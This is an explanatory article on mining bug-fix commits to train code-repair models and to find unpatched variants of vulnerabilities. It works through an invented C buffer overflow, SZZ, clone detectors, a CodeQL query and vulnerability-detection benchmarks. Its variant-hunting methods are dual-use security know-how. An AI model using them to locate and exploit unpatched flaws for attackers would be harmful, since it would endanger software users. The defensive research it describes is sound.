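# Bug-fix commits as training data for code repair and for finding similar vulnerabilities

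## What a bug-fix commit records

A bug-fix commit is a recorded change to a program's source code meant to correct faulty behaviour. Software projects routinely keep these records, and public projects together hold millions of them, each containing the broken code and the code that replaced it. Researchers have mined these records for about two decades, at first with statistical tools and more recently by training language models on them. A model can learn from enough examples to repair code and to recognise the kinds of mistakes that needed repair, which helps people find similar mistakes that haven't been fixed. Some of these are security vulnerabilities, so the same data may help programmers, defenders and attackers.

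### Repositories, commits and diffs

A repository is a project's source files together with the history of changes to them. Version-control software, most commonly Git, keeps that history. When a developer commits a finished piece of work, Git stores the result with her name, the date and a short message about the change. Git's manual compares each commit to a picture of all the project's files at that moment. A snapshot is such a picture without its history.

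Git computes a diff on request by comparing two snapshots, and marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign. People often confuse commits with diffs, and GitHub's blog post *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) explains the difference at length. Research on bug fixes mostly treats a commit as a message plus a diff, as *CommitShield* (2025) does. The difference matters for training data because someone who downloads only the latest snapshot gets the repaired code without the faulty version, while someone who copies the repository with Git normally gets every earlier version as well.

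In shared projects, a change often arrives as a pull request, a proposed set of commits that others review before it is merged into the main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request contains the description, the reviewers' comments, the commits, the results of automated tests and the diff. It can therefore preserve the reasons for a change and the attempts that reviewers rejected, while the final diff shows only the outcome.

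Commit messages range from a single word to several paragraphs. Linux kernel developers have an unusually helpful convention of adding a "Fixes:" line that names the earlier commit a fix repairs. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) counted 146,703 commits with a usable "Fixes:" tag among the kernel's roughly 1.5 million, about one in ten. This undercounts the fixes because developers adopted the tag gradually and some still leave it out.

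### One fix, worked through

Suppose a program receives records over a network. For each name in a record, the sender sends the name's length as a two-byte number, then the name. The following C code, invented for illustration, reads the name into memory.

```c
struct record {
    char name[64];
    char note[256];
};

/* Copy the next len bytes of the message to dst. */
int copy_bytes(struct message *m, char *dst, size_t len)
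{
    if (len > m->remaining)
        return -1;
    memcpy(dst, m->next, len);
    m->next += len;
    m->remaining -= len;
    return 0;
}

int parse_name(struct message *m, struct record *r)
{
    size_t len = read_u16(m);
    return copy_bytes(m, r->name, len);
}
```

The helper `copy_bytes` checks that the message contains `len` more bytes. It cannot check whether they fit at the destination, because in C it receives only the destination's address, not its size. The field `name` has room for 64 bytes, but a two-byte length can be as large as 65,535. If a sender announces a name of 5,000 bytes and sends them, the program writes far past the end of the field and overwrites whatever follows it in memory. This is a buffer overflow, a type of bug that attackers have long used to take control of programs.

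A developer notices and commits this change:

```diff
 int parse_name(struct message *m, struct record *r)
 {
     size_t len = read_u16(m);
+    if (len > sizeof(r->name))
+        return -1;
     return copy_bytes(m, r->name, len);
 }
```

For code repair, the diff pairs a faulty function with a working one. A model trained on many such pairs can learn the details of a length check as well as the general idea. In this diff, the check comes before the copy and gets the field's size from the compiler instead of repeating the number 64, so it will stay correct if somebody enlarges the field. It also reports failure with -1, as the helper already does.

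Removing the two added lines leaves a labelled example of the defect, in which the function uses a number from outside the program in a copy without checking it against the space available. The fault is a missing line, since none of the existing lines is wrong in itself. Such faults are common. *HAFixAgent* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 28.9% of the fixes for the 854 Java bugs in Defects4J, a standard collection for testing repair tools, only inserted new code.

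The diff is also a hint about where to look next. Elsewhere in the same file stands this function, which the developer did not touch:

```c
int parse_note(struct message *m, struct record *r)
{
    size_t len = read_u16(m);
    return copy_bytes(m, r->note, len);
}
```

`parse_note` has the same flaw, with room for 256 bytes instead of 64. It does not appear in the diff, but anyone who understands the fix will want to look for other calls to `copy_bytes` that take their length from the message, and a text search of the repository finds them quickly. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*, the manual for a code-searching tool, defines variant analysis as using a known vulnerability as a seed to find similar problems. In this example, the commit to `parse_name` is the seed commit and `parse_note` is the variant.

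*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 cases in which a security fix to the Linux kernel was incomplete or wrong. One recurring cause was that a developer understood the bug and fixed it in one place but missed similar bugs elsewhere. For example, a 2016 fix covered several of the kernel's filesystems but missed tmpfs, which then needed its own fix and vulnerability number. Liu and colleagues found their cases largely by searching public databases for words such as "incomplete", so the collection can't be used to estimate how often this happens. They advise developers to check other call sites, similar functions and parallel subsystems after each fix, and an attacker could check the same places for bugs the fix missed.

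Real fixes are also less tidy than the invented one. *Fixseeker* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair to a kernel driver for wireless cards that likewise added a missing bounds check, in this case on a station number. The old function had no way to report failure, so the developer also had to change what it returned and the code that called it. Cheng and colleagues found that more than 70% of 11,900 security fixes in six programming languages changed at least two separate blocks of lines. Sometimes those blocks repeat one edit in several places, which means the developer had already found some of the variants.

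### Why a security fix looks like any other fix

The two lines added to `parse_name` are a security fix because a stranger on the network chooses the value of `len`, but the diff does not contain that fact. If the records came from a trusted file on the user's own computer, the same two lines would fix an ordinary bug, perhaps an occasional crash. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Heimdal, an authentication system. The developer corrected a condition in one function to prevent a crash in another function, which the commit did not change.

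The size of a fix is little help in telling security fixes from other bug fixes. In the Linux kernel, Beale found that the median fix for a bug with a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, changes 7 lines, compared with 6 for all tagged fixes. An older study by Li and Paxson, which Beale cites, also found a median of 7 lines for security fixes across 682 open-source projects, but found them smaller and more local than other bug fixes. The way the kernel project assigns CVEs may explain part of the disagreement. The project says in *CVEs* that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable and that this is often not evident when a developer fixes it. Its team therefore assigns CVE numbers very liberally, and admits that it still misses some fixes. Fixes with such a broad label are unlikely to look very different from the rest.

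Two commits can also look alike when only one fixes the vulnerability. *Favia* (Storhaug, Sun and Li, 2026) gives an example from Pomm, a PHP database library with a flaw that let attackers insert their own commands into a database query. The fix added code to neutralise quotation marks and backslashes in one component. Another commit changed how a neighbouring component handles backslashes, but had no effect on the flaw. To tell the two apart, a reader has to know which component was vulnerable and check whether the commit changes it.

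Language models also struggle to recognize security fixes from code alone. Loose and colleagues trained 270 models to identify security fixes and found that the models relied mainly on the commit message. With false alarms limited to 0.5% of harmless commits, every model trained only on code missed at least 80% of the security fixes. The researchers then examined a sample of the fixes with a CVE that the largest model had missed, and most of the diffs contained no familiar security pattern.

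A commit message could state that the change fixes a vulnerability, but many projects deliberately leave this out. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, tells its developers that a commit message must not mention that the change fixes a vulnerability. Attackers can see a public commit at once, while users need time to receive and install the new version. A security fix whose message does not mention the vulnerability is a silent fix. For example, the developer of the parser might write "Tidy length handling in parse_name", which is true but does not reveal the vulnerability to someone who does not read the code. *VFDelta* (2024) describes an Apache project whose developers committed a fix on 24 November 2022 with no hint of the vulnerability in the message. The vulnerability entered the US government's public database on 13 December.

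After a vulnerability is disclosed, the Apache Software Foundation asks projects that use Subversion, an older version-control system, to add the CVE number to the commit's log entry. It tells projects that use Git not to do this, because editing a published commit causes many problems. A person who gathers training data from a Git repository years later therefore still finds the uninformative message, and any security label is in a separate database.

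### Two routes into a model

Training a language model adjusts its weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Training usually runs in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses an enormous, varied corpus that typically includes a good deal of source code. Fine-tuning comes last and uses a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want. According to the definition in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), mid-training comes between the two and usually uses an intermediate amount of data. It mixes specialised material with general text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists coding among the skills that developers use this stage to strengthen. Bug-fix data can enter at any of the three stages, as raw files and commits in pretraining, a large selected collection in mid-training,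 or checked pairs of buggy and fixed code in fine-tuning.

Training on bug fixes changes a model's weights, whatever the stage. The model usually picks up a general tendency, such as putting a length check before a copy, but sometimes it retains a particular fix almost word for word. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined a popular test of 500 real problems from Python projects, each with the fix the project's developers adopted. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about these problems. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem's description, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 received a task number and part of a sentence about the web framework Django, and wrote out the exact condition the developers had added. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave both the faulty line and its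 replacement from only a task number.

These results show that models do store individual fixes in their weights, but OpenAI did not trace where the fixes came from. The training data could have contained both versions of a line in a commit, a pull request, two snapshots from different years, or a stray copy of the test itself.

A model can also get commit history through its context, the text it is given while it works. Many coding tools now run a model as an agent, which can open files and run commands in a repository over many steps. The agent can read old commits if its copy of the repository includes them. Shi and colleagues note that most repair agents work only from the current snapshot of the code. They told their agent which lines were faulty and gave it information from the last commit that changed those lines. With the strongest of three models, the best way of supplying this history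 increased the number of Defects4J bugs repaired by 4.4%. With weaker models, the largest gain was 64.3%. When a fix only adds lines, as in `parse_name`, there is no faulty line whose last commit the agent can look up, so it has to use the history of the surrounding code.

Either route could lead a model to `parse_note`. A model trained on thousands of missing length checks might notice this one without seeing the commit history. A model with no special training on fixes might read the commit to `parse_name`, search for other callers of `copy_bytes`, and find the bug that way. Google's Big Sleep agent, which found an unknown bug in the SQLite database engine in 2024, started from recent commits in its context, though its model had also been trained on a lot of code. The two routes are hard to separate in practice, and they call for different controls. Removing commits from a training corpus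 changes what a model learns from it, but any agent with access to the repository can still read its full history.

That limit matters for proposals to filter fix data out of training. Could an AI developer remove bug-fix commits, or only the security fixes among them, to make a model worse at finding unfixed vulnerabilities but not at program repair? And how much would filtering achieve if the model can still read those commits in its context?

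## Mining histories and hunting repeated bugs before language models

Git does not mark which commits fix bugs, so anyone collecting fixes must first identify them. In the early 2000s, researchers found a clue in log messages, where developers often wrote the number of the bug they were fixing. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, based a scoring system on these numbers and tried it on two large open-source projects, the Eclipse programming environment and the Mozilla browser.

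Their program treated every number in a log message as a possible bug number. It gave the number one point if it looked like a bug reference, such as "bug 53784", and another if the message contained a word such as "fixed" or "patch" or consisted only of numbers. The 2004 in "Updated copyrights to 2004" got no points. The program then looked up the number in the project's bug database and added one point for each of four conditions: developers had marked the bug as fixed, the log message repeated the bug's title, the bug was assigned to the developer who made the commit, and someone had attached a changed file to the bug report. It accepted a link with at least two points from the database, or with one from the database and at least one from the message.

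One Eclipse developer wrote the commit message "Fixed bug 53784: .class file missing from jar file export". The program that linked commits to bug reports gave the message its top score for wording, but the developer had mistyped the bug number, which should have been 53284. Report 53784 described something else, so the program discarded a real fix. Even before it dropped the weakest links, the program had connected only 47% of Eclipse's fixed bugs and 55% of Mozilla's to any commit. Datasets built this way over-represent developers who write careful log messages.

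### Tracing a fix back to the mistake

The same paper introduced an algorithm now called SZZ, after its authors' initials. It assumes that the lines a fix removes or rewrites are the lines that contained the bug, so the last commit to change those lines before the fix probably introduced the bug.

Śliwerski and colleagues illustrate the steps with a file named Foo.java in CVS, an older version-control system that numbers each file's revisions. A user reported bug 42233 on 3 April 2003, and a developer later fixed it in revision 1.18.

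1. Compare revision 1.18 with 1.17, the last one without the fix. The developer rewrote lines 20 and 40 and deleted line 60.
2. Look up the last revision that changed each of those lines. CVS has an `annotate` command for this, and Git has `git blame`.
3. Discard any revision made after the bug report, because it can't have caused a problem that somebody had already noticed.

| Line in 1.17 | Code | Last changed in | Before the report? |
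|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | `return i/0;` | 1.11, 12 February 2003 | Yes |
| 40 | `return 42;` | 1.14, 23 May 2003 | No |
| 60 | `int i=0;` | 1.16, 10 June 2003 | No |

Only revision 1.11 remains, and line 20 contains an obvious bug, a division by zero. The full algorithm makes two exceptions to the date rule. It keeps a late revision if that revision was itself a fix, since it may have been a failed first attempt, or if it is a plausible cause of some other bug.

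SZZ identified 23.7% of the fixes in Eclipse as later needing fixes themselves, compared with 8.1% of other changes. In Mozilla, the figures were 45.2% and 38.1%. If the method is even roughly accurate, many of the fixes in any training set were themselves faulty.

SZZ has no old lines to trace when a fix only adds lines, as the fix to `parse_name` did. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, describes the algorithm as "intrinsically unable" to handle such fixes. Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *SZZBench*, confirmed this by running four SZZ tools in nine configurations on small artificial histories for which they knew the right answer. In 14 of the histories, the bug was an omission or a deletion and the fix only added code. No tool returned any commits for these 14. This is a serious gap because such fixes are common.

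SZZ can also pick the wrong commit when a fix does delete something. *LLMBisect* (2025) gives an example from the Linux kernel code that manages temperature sensors. Some error-handling code set a pointer named `tz` to NULL, so it no longer pointed to anything. This was harmless until a later commit added a line that used `tz` again, which could crash the kernel. The fix deleted the line that set `tz` to NULL, so SZZ picks the commit that added that line instead of the later commit that introduced the bug.

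LLMBisect replaces the fixed rule with a language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and a series of comparisons. It first draws up three lists of suspects:

- commits that changed the same functions as the fix
- commits that changed the lines the model considers critical to the bug
- commits connected to a function, variable or earlier commit that the fix's message mentions.

In each of the three lists, the model marks every commit that might be responsible, then compares the marked commits and chooses one. The three chosen commits are then compared seven times, and a majority vote decides between them.

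In a test on 200 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, LLMBisect found the commit that introduced the bug for 182. V-SZZ, a version of SZZ adapted to vulnerabilities, found it for 102, and V0Finder, which compares whole functions across versions, found it for 66. V-SZZ failed on all 28 cases where the fix had deleted no lines, while LLMBisect solved 27 of them. The model was about as accurate on vulnerabilities from 2024, after its training data ended, as on those from 2023, so its results probably didn't come only from memorized answers.

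Much of the gain came from the comparisons. When the researchers showed the model one commit at a time, starting with the newest, and stopped at the first yes, accuracy was 30.5%, because the model answered yes too readily. Removing the commit messages also lowered accuracy, from 91% to 71%. The test may overstate the method's accuracy, because every fix in it originally carried a "Fixes:" tag, which the researchers removed, and developers who add the tag may also write better commit messages.

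A newer experiment suggests that a model can find the commit that introduced a bug with less help. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 79 fixes to Java programs, along with each project's earlier history, and let it choose how to search. It scored 0.771 on F1, a measure that combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of bug-introducing commits it found. Basic SZZ scored 0.392. The agent usually skimmed the list of commits and then opened the promising ones, and only 24 of its 1,808 Git commands were `git blame`. Without commit messages, its score fell only to 0.751, though it needed about a third more steps.

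Some of the reference answers were unreliable. They came from *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021), which collected fixes whose developers had named the commit that caused the bug. Kondo and colleagues examined the 22 cases where the agent had disagreed with the reference at least once, and concluded that the agent was wrong in six and the reference in seven. The other nine were ambiguous, often because one commit had introduced a bug and another had triggered it.

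### Finding copies that nobody patched

SZZ works backwards from a fix. Variant analysis also starts from a fix, and the easiest variants to find are copies. Programmers often copy code from one project into another, and fixing the original doesn't fix the copy.

Jang, Agrawal and Brumley (2012), in *ReDeBug*, give the example of Expat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In 2009 its developers fixed a loop by changing the condition `ptr != end` to `ptr < end`. Two years later the researchers found the old loop in 386 other places.

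The search tool ReDeBug first normalises source code by removing comments and extra spaces and converting it to lower case. It then slides a four-line window over each file and turns each window into a few numbers with hash functions, which always give the same result for the same text. It stores each file's numbers in a Bloom filter, a compact table that can quickly rule out windows the file does not contain. To search for a bug, ReDeBug takes the lines that a patch deleted, plus a few unchanged lines around them, and processes them the same way. It selects a file only if all the windows match, then checks the text itself because a Bloom filter occasionally gives a false match. If a patch only adds lines, ReDeBug searches for the unchanged lines around the gap.

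ReDeBug used 376 security patches to search 2.1 billion lines of code, mostly from Linux distributions and the hosting site SourceForge, and found 15,546 unpatched copies. The search took less than eight minutes on a desktop computer, though preparing the database took much longer. The researchers reported 1,532 of the copies to Debian, one of the distributions, and developers had confirmed 145 as real bugs by the time of publication. A copy is not always dangerous, since some programs include old library code that they never build. Copies can also survive for a long time. In a second article titled *ReDeBug*, Jang, Woo and Brumley describe a patch for missing checks on incomplete data that 93 packages still lacked more than 800 days later.

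Renaming one variable is enough to hide a copy from ReDeBug. *VUDDY* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2017) deals with this by replacing names before comparing whole functions. It substitutes one standard word for every parameter, another for every local variable, and others for data types and the names of called functions. It then removes spaces and comments and stores the length and hash of the resulting text. Two functions match if their lengths and hashes are both the same.

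VUDDY got its examples of vulnerable code from bug-fix commits. Kim and colleagues searched the histories of eight projects, including Linux and Android, for commit messages containing "CVE-20", the start of any recent CVE number, and took the version of each function from just before the fix. They collected 5,664 vulnerable functions this way and found 133,812 matches in 25,253 projects on GitHub. The search misses security fixes whose commit messages don't mention a CVE number, which is one reason researchers later built classifiers for security fixes.

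VUDDY would still miss the variant in the invented parser. After all the substitutions, the faulty `parse_name` and its neighbour `parse_note` look like this:

```text
parse_name: dtypelvar=funccall(fparam);returnfunccall(fparam,fparam->name,lvar);
parse_note: dtypelvar=funccall(fparam);returnfunccall(fparam,fparam->note,lvar);
```

Both texts are 68 characters long, but VUDDY does not replace the names of record fields, so `name` and `note` give the two functions different hashes and VUDDY does not match them.

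A looser comparison would catch this pair, but it could also report functions that somebody has already repaired. Kim and colleagues point out that a security fix is often a single inserted `if`, so a tool that ignores inserted lines can't tell the repaired function from the vulnerable one. Other fixes only change a constant or the order of two statements, and a tool that ignores those differences has the same problem. *MOVERY* (Woo, Hong and colleagues, 2022) tries to avoid this by comparing only the lines most relevant to the vulnerability and its fix, which also lets it find copies that programmers have since modified. But two programmers can make the same mistake without copying anything, and their code may then have little text in common.

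### Writing a bug down as a query

GitHub's CodeQL searches for what code does, so the wording matters less. It turns a program into a database of its functions, calls, variables and conditions, from which it can also work out how values travel between them. A researcher who has understood a bug then describes it in a query. For the missing length check, a simple query could look like this, without its import lines:

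```ql
from FunctionCall read, FunctionCall copy
where
  read.getTarget().hasName("read_u16") and
  copy.getTarget().hasName("copy_bytes") and
  DataFlow::localExprFlow(read, copy.getArgument(2)) and
  not exists(IfStmt check |
    check.getEnclosingFunction() = copy.getEnclosingFunction() and
    DataFlow::localExprFlow(read, check.getCondition().getAChild*())
  )
select copy
```

The first conditions find calls to `copy_bytes` whose third argument, the length, came from `read_u16`. (CodeQL counts arguments from zero.) The last condition excludes a call if an `if` anywhere in the same function tests that length. In the repaired file, the query skips `parse_name` and returns `parse_note`. The result would be the same if a programmer had renamed every variable or put fifty unrelated lines between the calls to `read_u16` and `copy_bytes`.

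The researcher can now widen the pattern, for example from `read_u16` to every function that reads from the network. This finds more bugs, but usually also more harmless code that someone has to review. The test for a missing check is crude, because a line such as `if (len == 0)` would count as a check and the query would miss a real overflow. A more careful query could test whether the `if` limits the length to the size of the field, but it would take longer to write.

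Before writing a query, someone has to read the original fix and decide which of its features matter. Google's Big Sleep used a language model for this step in 2024. Queries also work better for bugs that are easy to describe in general terms, such as a missing check. A mistake in one program's own rules about who can see which file may have no useful general form.

### How often attackers used a variant

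Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, began to count how often real attackers exploited variants. Its counts cover zero-days, here meaning vulnerabilities that attackers were already using when defenders discovered them. The first figure below comes from *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021). Stone (2022) gives a count for the first months of 2022, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gives the figure for the whole year.

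| Period | Exploited zero-days found | Variants of earlier bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The numbers are small and include only attacks that somebody noticed. Google also says that part of the increase may come from defenders getting better at recognising variants. Its broad definition of a variant includes the same mistake in another place, bugs that the first patch didn't fully fix, and old bugs that came back when a later change undid the fix. Searching for similar code elsewhere would help mainly with the first kind.

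A bug in FreeType, a library that Chrome uses to draw fonts, shows how similar old and new bugs can be. In 2014 its developers fixed an overflow by rejecting images that were too wide or too tall. But the function cut the width and height from 32 bits to 16 before checking them, so a very large value could become small and pass. Attackers were exploiting this in 2020. The new fix moved the check earlier in the function and applied it to the original values. A search for unpatched copies would have missed the bug, because the function already contained the 2014 patch.

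Attackers also reuse their own work. Between December 2018 and January 2020, defenders found attacks on four closely related bugs in Internet Explorer, and Google attributed all four to the same group. Stone prints test code for each bug, and some versions differ by only a few lines. One of Microsoft's patches did not stop the example it was meant to fix.

Attackers as well as defenders can learn from a published patch. Academic researchers showed in 2008 that someone can work back from a patch to the vulnerability it fixes, and Jang and colleagues warned that an attacker could use a tool like ReDeBug to find unpatched copies of the vulnerable code. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a copy or a variant, because the fix is slow to reach users. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, described phones that were still vulnerable after ARM, the maker of their graphics chip, had released fixes. In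 a similar case, ARM fixed a bug in October 2022, Google found attackers using it in November, and Android did not include the fix until April 2023.

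## Neural models trained on pairs of buggy and fixed code

The tools in the previous section mostly follow rules that people wrote, such as which names to replace before comparing two functions. In the late 2010s, researchers began training neural networks on bug fixes. *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild* (Tufano, Watson and colleagues, 2018) treated repair as a kind of translation. Its model learned from pairs of Java methods (functions), one from before a fix and one from after, just as a translation program can learn from pairs of French and English sentences.

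### From a commit to a training pair

The study started with about 10 million public GitHub commits from March 2011 to October 2017 whose messages contained "fix" or "solve" together with "bug", "issue", "problem" or "error". Two of the researchers checked a sample of 384 and judged 97.6% to be real bug fixes. Limiting the set to commits that changed one to five Java files left 787,178.

A program paired the old and new versions of each method and kept the pairs that differed, about 2.3 million in total. A commit that changed three methods produced three separate pairs, so the model couldn't learn that the edits belonged together.

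Programmers invent names freely, and a model of that time could not handle so many different words. The researchers therefore replaced most names and values with numbered placeholders, keeping only 272 very common ones, such as `i`, `size` and `0`. The same treatment turns the invented `parse_name` into this:

```text
Before the fix:
int METHOD_1(struct TYPE_1 *VAR_1, struct TYPE_2 *VAR_2) {
    size_t VAR_3 = METHOD_2(VAR_1);
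    return METHOD_3(VAR_1, VAR_2->VAR_4, VAR_3);
}

After the fix:
int METHOD_1(struct TYPE_1 *VAR_1, struct TYPE_2 *VAR_2) {
    size_t VAR_3 = METHOD_2(VAR_1);
    if (VAR_3 > sizeof(VAR_2->VAR_4))
        return -1;
    return METHOD_3(VAR_1, VAR_2->VAR_4, VAR_3);
}
```

The unfixed `parse_note` produces the same "before" text, because its field name also becomes `VAR_4`. A model that had learned this pair would write the same check for `parse_note`, and restoring the real names would give the correct `sizeof(r->note)`. But someone would first have to find `parse_note` and give it to the model.

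After dropping methods of more than 100 tokens (words and symbols), the researchers had about 124,000 pairs. They trained a network to write the fixed method one token at a time, given the buggy method and whatever it had written so far. In symbols, if x is the buggy method and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the fixed one, training raises this probability:

P(fixed | buggy) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

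An answer counted as correct only if it matched the developer's fix token for token, which is a strict test because there is often more than one good way to fix a bug. With one attempt, the model fixed 9.22% of methods of up to 50 tokens and 3.22% of longer ones. With 50 attempts, it fixed 50.16% and 28.55%, but a programmer given 50 suggestions still has to find the right one.

Microsoft's DeepDebug used the same pairs with a much larger network and no placeholders. In *Generating Bug-Fixes Using Pretrained Transformers*, Drain, Svyatkovskiy and colleagues (2021) studied how much a model improves if it is trained on other data before the fixes. They hid parts of Java files from 67,000 GitHub repositories and trained the model to fill in the gaps. Some versions started from BART, a public model already trained in a similar way on English text.

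| Training before the fix pairs | Bugs fixed on the first attempt, out of 12,380 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,049 |
| Java files | 1,392 |
| English text | 1,415 |
| English text, then Java files | 1,839 |

The paper reports that pretraining on Java files increased the share of bugs fixed by 33% over no pretraining, and that starting with English before Java increased it by a further 32%. Together, these relative gains raised the share from 8.5% to 14.9%. The pretraining used no pairs of buggy and fixed code, so a model can get a good deal of its repair ability from ordinary text and code. Some of the gain from Java may have come from memorization, since the Java files and the test bugs both came from GitHub and the files could have included fixed versions of those bugs.

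About two thirds of the successful fixes only deleted code. Many of the failures were unavoidable because the buggy method alone didn't contain enough information. In one example, a method moved a position counter back by one, and nothing in it showed whether the lowest valid position was 0 or −1.

### Ordinary fixes and security fixes

Confirmed security fixes are scarce. Big-Vul, a widely used collection, covers 3,754 vulnerabilities, and CVEfixes, a similar one, covers 5,365. In *Neural Transfer Learning for Repairing Security Vulnerabilities in C Code*, Chen, Kommrusch and Monperrus (2021) tried to make up for the shortage with ordinary bug fixes. They searched 729 million commits from 2017 and 2018 for messages about fixing bugs and obtained 534,858 training pairs in C. They trained their system, VRepair, on these pairs first and then on about 2,200 to 2,400 vulnerability fixes.

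VRepair receives a function with the first vulnerable line marked and the type of vulnerability labeled. It writes only the tokens that should change, plus three tokens of existing code to show where they go. For `parse_name`, the right answer would be `m ) ;` followed by the new length check. The researchers counted a vulnerability as fixed if any of 50 answers matched the developer's fix exactly.

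| Training data | Fixed in Big-Vul | Fixed in CVEfixes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability fixes only | 7.86% | 11.29% |
| Restoring randomly damaged code, then vulnerability fixes | 13.36% | 13.34% |
| Ordinary fixes only | 18.24% | 15.98% |
| Ordinary fixes, then vulnerability fixes | 21.86% | 22.73% |

A model trained only on ordinary fixes repaired more vulnerabilities than one trained only on vulnerability fixes. It also had more than 200 times as many examples, so this doesn't mean that an ordinary fix is a more useful training example than a security fix. The randomly damaged code is a useful control because it came from the same collection of C functions, but a program had hidden or deleted some of the tokens. Training on it helped less than training on real fixes, so VRepair was learning something about repair as well as about C.

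The gap widened when Chen and colleagues trained the model on older vulnerabilities and tested it on the most recent ones, as a real user would have to. When trained on vulnerability fixes alone, the model repaired 9 of 603 vulnerabilities in Big-Vul and 1 of 795 in CVEfixes. When trained on bug fixes as well, it repaired 116 and 129.

The ordinary fixes included some security fixes, because "vulnerability" was one of the search words, and the search would also have found silent security fixes. It may have found some of the test answers in Big-Vul, whose newest vulnerabilities date from 2018 and 2019. The CVEfixes result is less likely to be affected by this overlap, because those vulnerabilities became public from June 2019 onwards, after the ordinary fixes end.

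Security fixes still helped, especially with buffer errors like the one in `parse_name`. The random CVEfixes test set has 102 of these errors. The model trained only on ordinary fixes repaired 9 of them, the one trained only on vulnerability fixes repaired 13, and the one trained on both repaired 23. Across all types of vulnerability, the model trained without security fixes kept 83% of the full system's score on Big-Vul and 70% on CVEfixes. Leaving only the labelled security fixes out of the training data would therefore have removed some, but not most, of these small models' ability to repair vulnerabilities.

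### The same pairs as labels

Researchers have also used the same commits to train detectors, which classify functions as vulnerable or safe. When a security fix changes a function, Big-Vul and several similar datasets label the old version as vulnerable and the new version as safe. They also label functions that the commit didn't change as safe.

Labeling every function changed in a fix commit as "vulnerable" causes errors when the commit also contains other changes. A developer who fixes a vulnerability may also tidy the spacing in another function or update functions that call the repaired one, and these get the label too. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) checked samples of 50 functions labeled vulnerable. In Devign, a dataset where paid annotators labeled the commits, only 24% were vulnerable. Earlier researchers had found 25% in Big-Vul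 and 60% in DiverseVul. SVEN, whose creators checked functions by hand, reached 94% but contains only about 1,600 functions.

The rule can also cause the opposite error. In the invented commit, the developer didn't touch `parse_note`, so a dataset built this way would label it safe. The repaired function would then train a detector to treat the missing check as important, while `parse_note` would train it to ignore the check. Any variant that a developer overlooked in the same file could be mislabelled in the same way.

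Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. They labeled a function vulnerable if it was the only one the security fix changed, if the public description of the vulnerability named it, or if the description named its file and the fix changed no other function in that file. In their samples, 86% to 92% of these labels were correct. They also removed duplicates, because in one older dataset 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training data, and they put the newest commits in the test set. PrimeVul still treats unchanged functions as safe, so it would mislabel `parse_note`.

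Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, an open code model with 7 billion parameters, on Big-Vul. Its F1 score was 68.26% on Big-Vul's test set but 3.09% on PrimeVul's. Training on PrimeVul instead raised the PrimeVul score only to 18.05%. The drop is partly because fewer than 3% of the functions in PrimeVul's test set are vulnerable, and F1 falls when vulnerable functions are rare. But the model trained on Big-Vul also did much worse on a measure that doesn't depend on how rare they are. With false alarms limited to 0.5% of safe functions, it missed 69% of the vulnerable functions in Big-Vul and 97% of those in PrimeVul.

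### Telling a function from its patched version

PrimeVul's hardest test pairs each vulnerable function with its fixed version, and the two share at least 80% of their text. The model classifies each function separately and has to flag the vulnerable one and clear the fixed one. It fails if it flags both, clears both, or swaps the two labels. A detector that only recognises risky-looking code will give both versions the same label.

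In 2024, Ding and colleagues tested whether models could tell vulnerable functions from their fixed versions in the PrimeVul dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, labeled both functions correctly in 12.94% of pairs. It labeled both vulnerable in 54.26% and swapped the labels in 8.33%. The best open model trained on PrimeVul got 3.01% of pairs right and usually labeled both functions safe. Random guessing got 22.70% right.

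That comparison makes GPT-4 look worse than it was. Suppose a detector ignores the code and flags each function with probability p. It gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses the same share, flagging only the fixed version. With a fair coin, both shares are 25%. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) therefore subtracts the reversed pairs from the correct ones. A coin then scores zero, and GPT-4's 2024 result is about 5 points, which is poor but better than chance.

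Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models from AI companies on six sets of pairs, and another 61 open models on the largest set. The seven got between 6% and 25% of pairs right. These are some of their results on 1,000 pairs from the largest set:

| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
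| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% |

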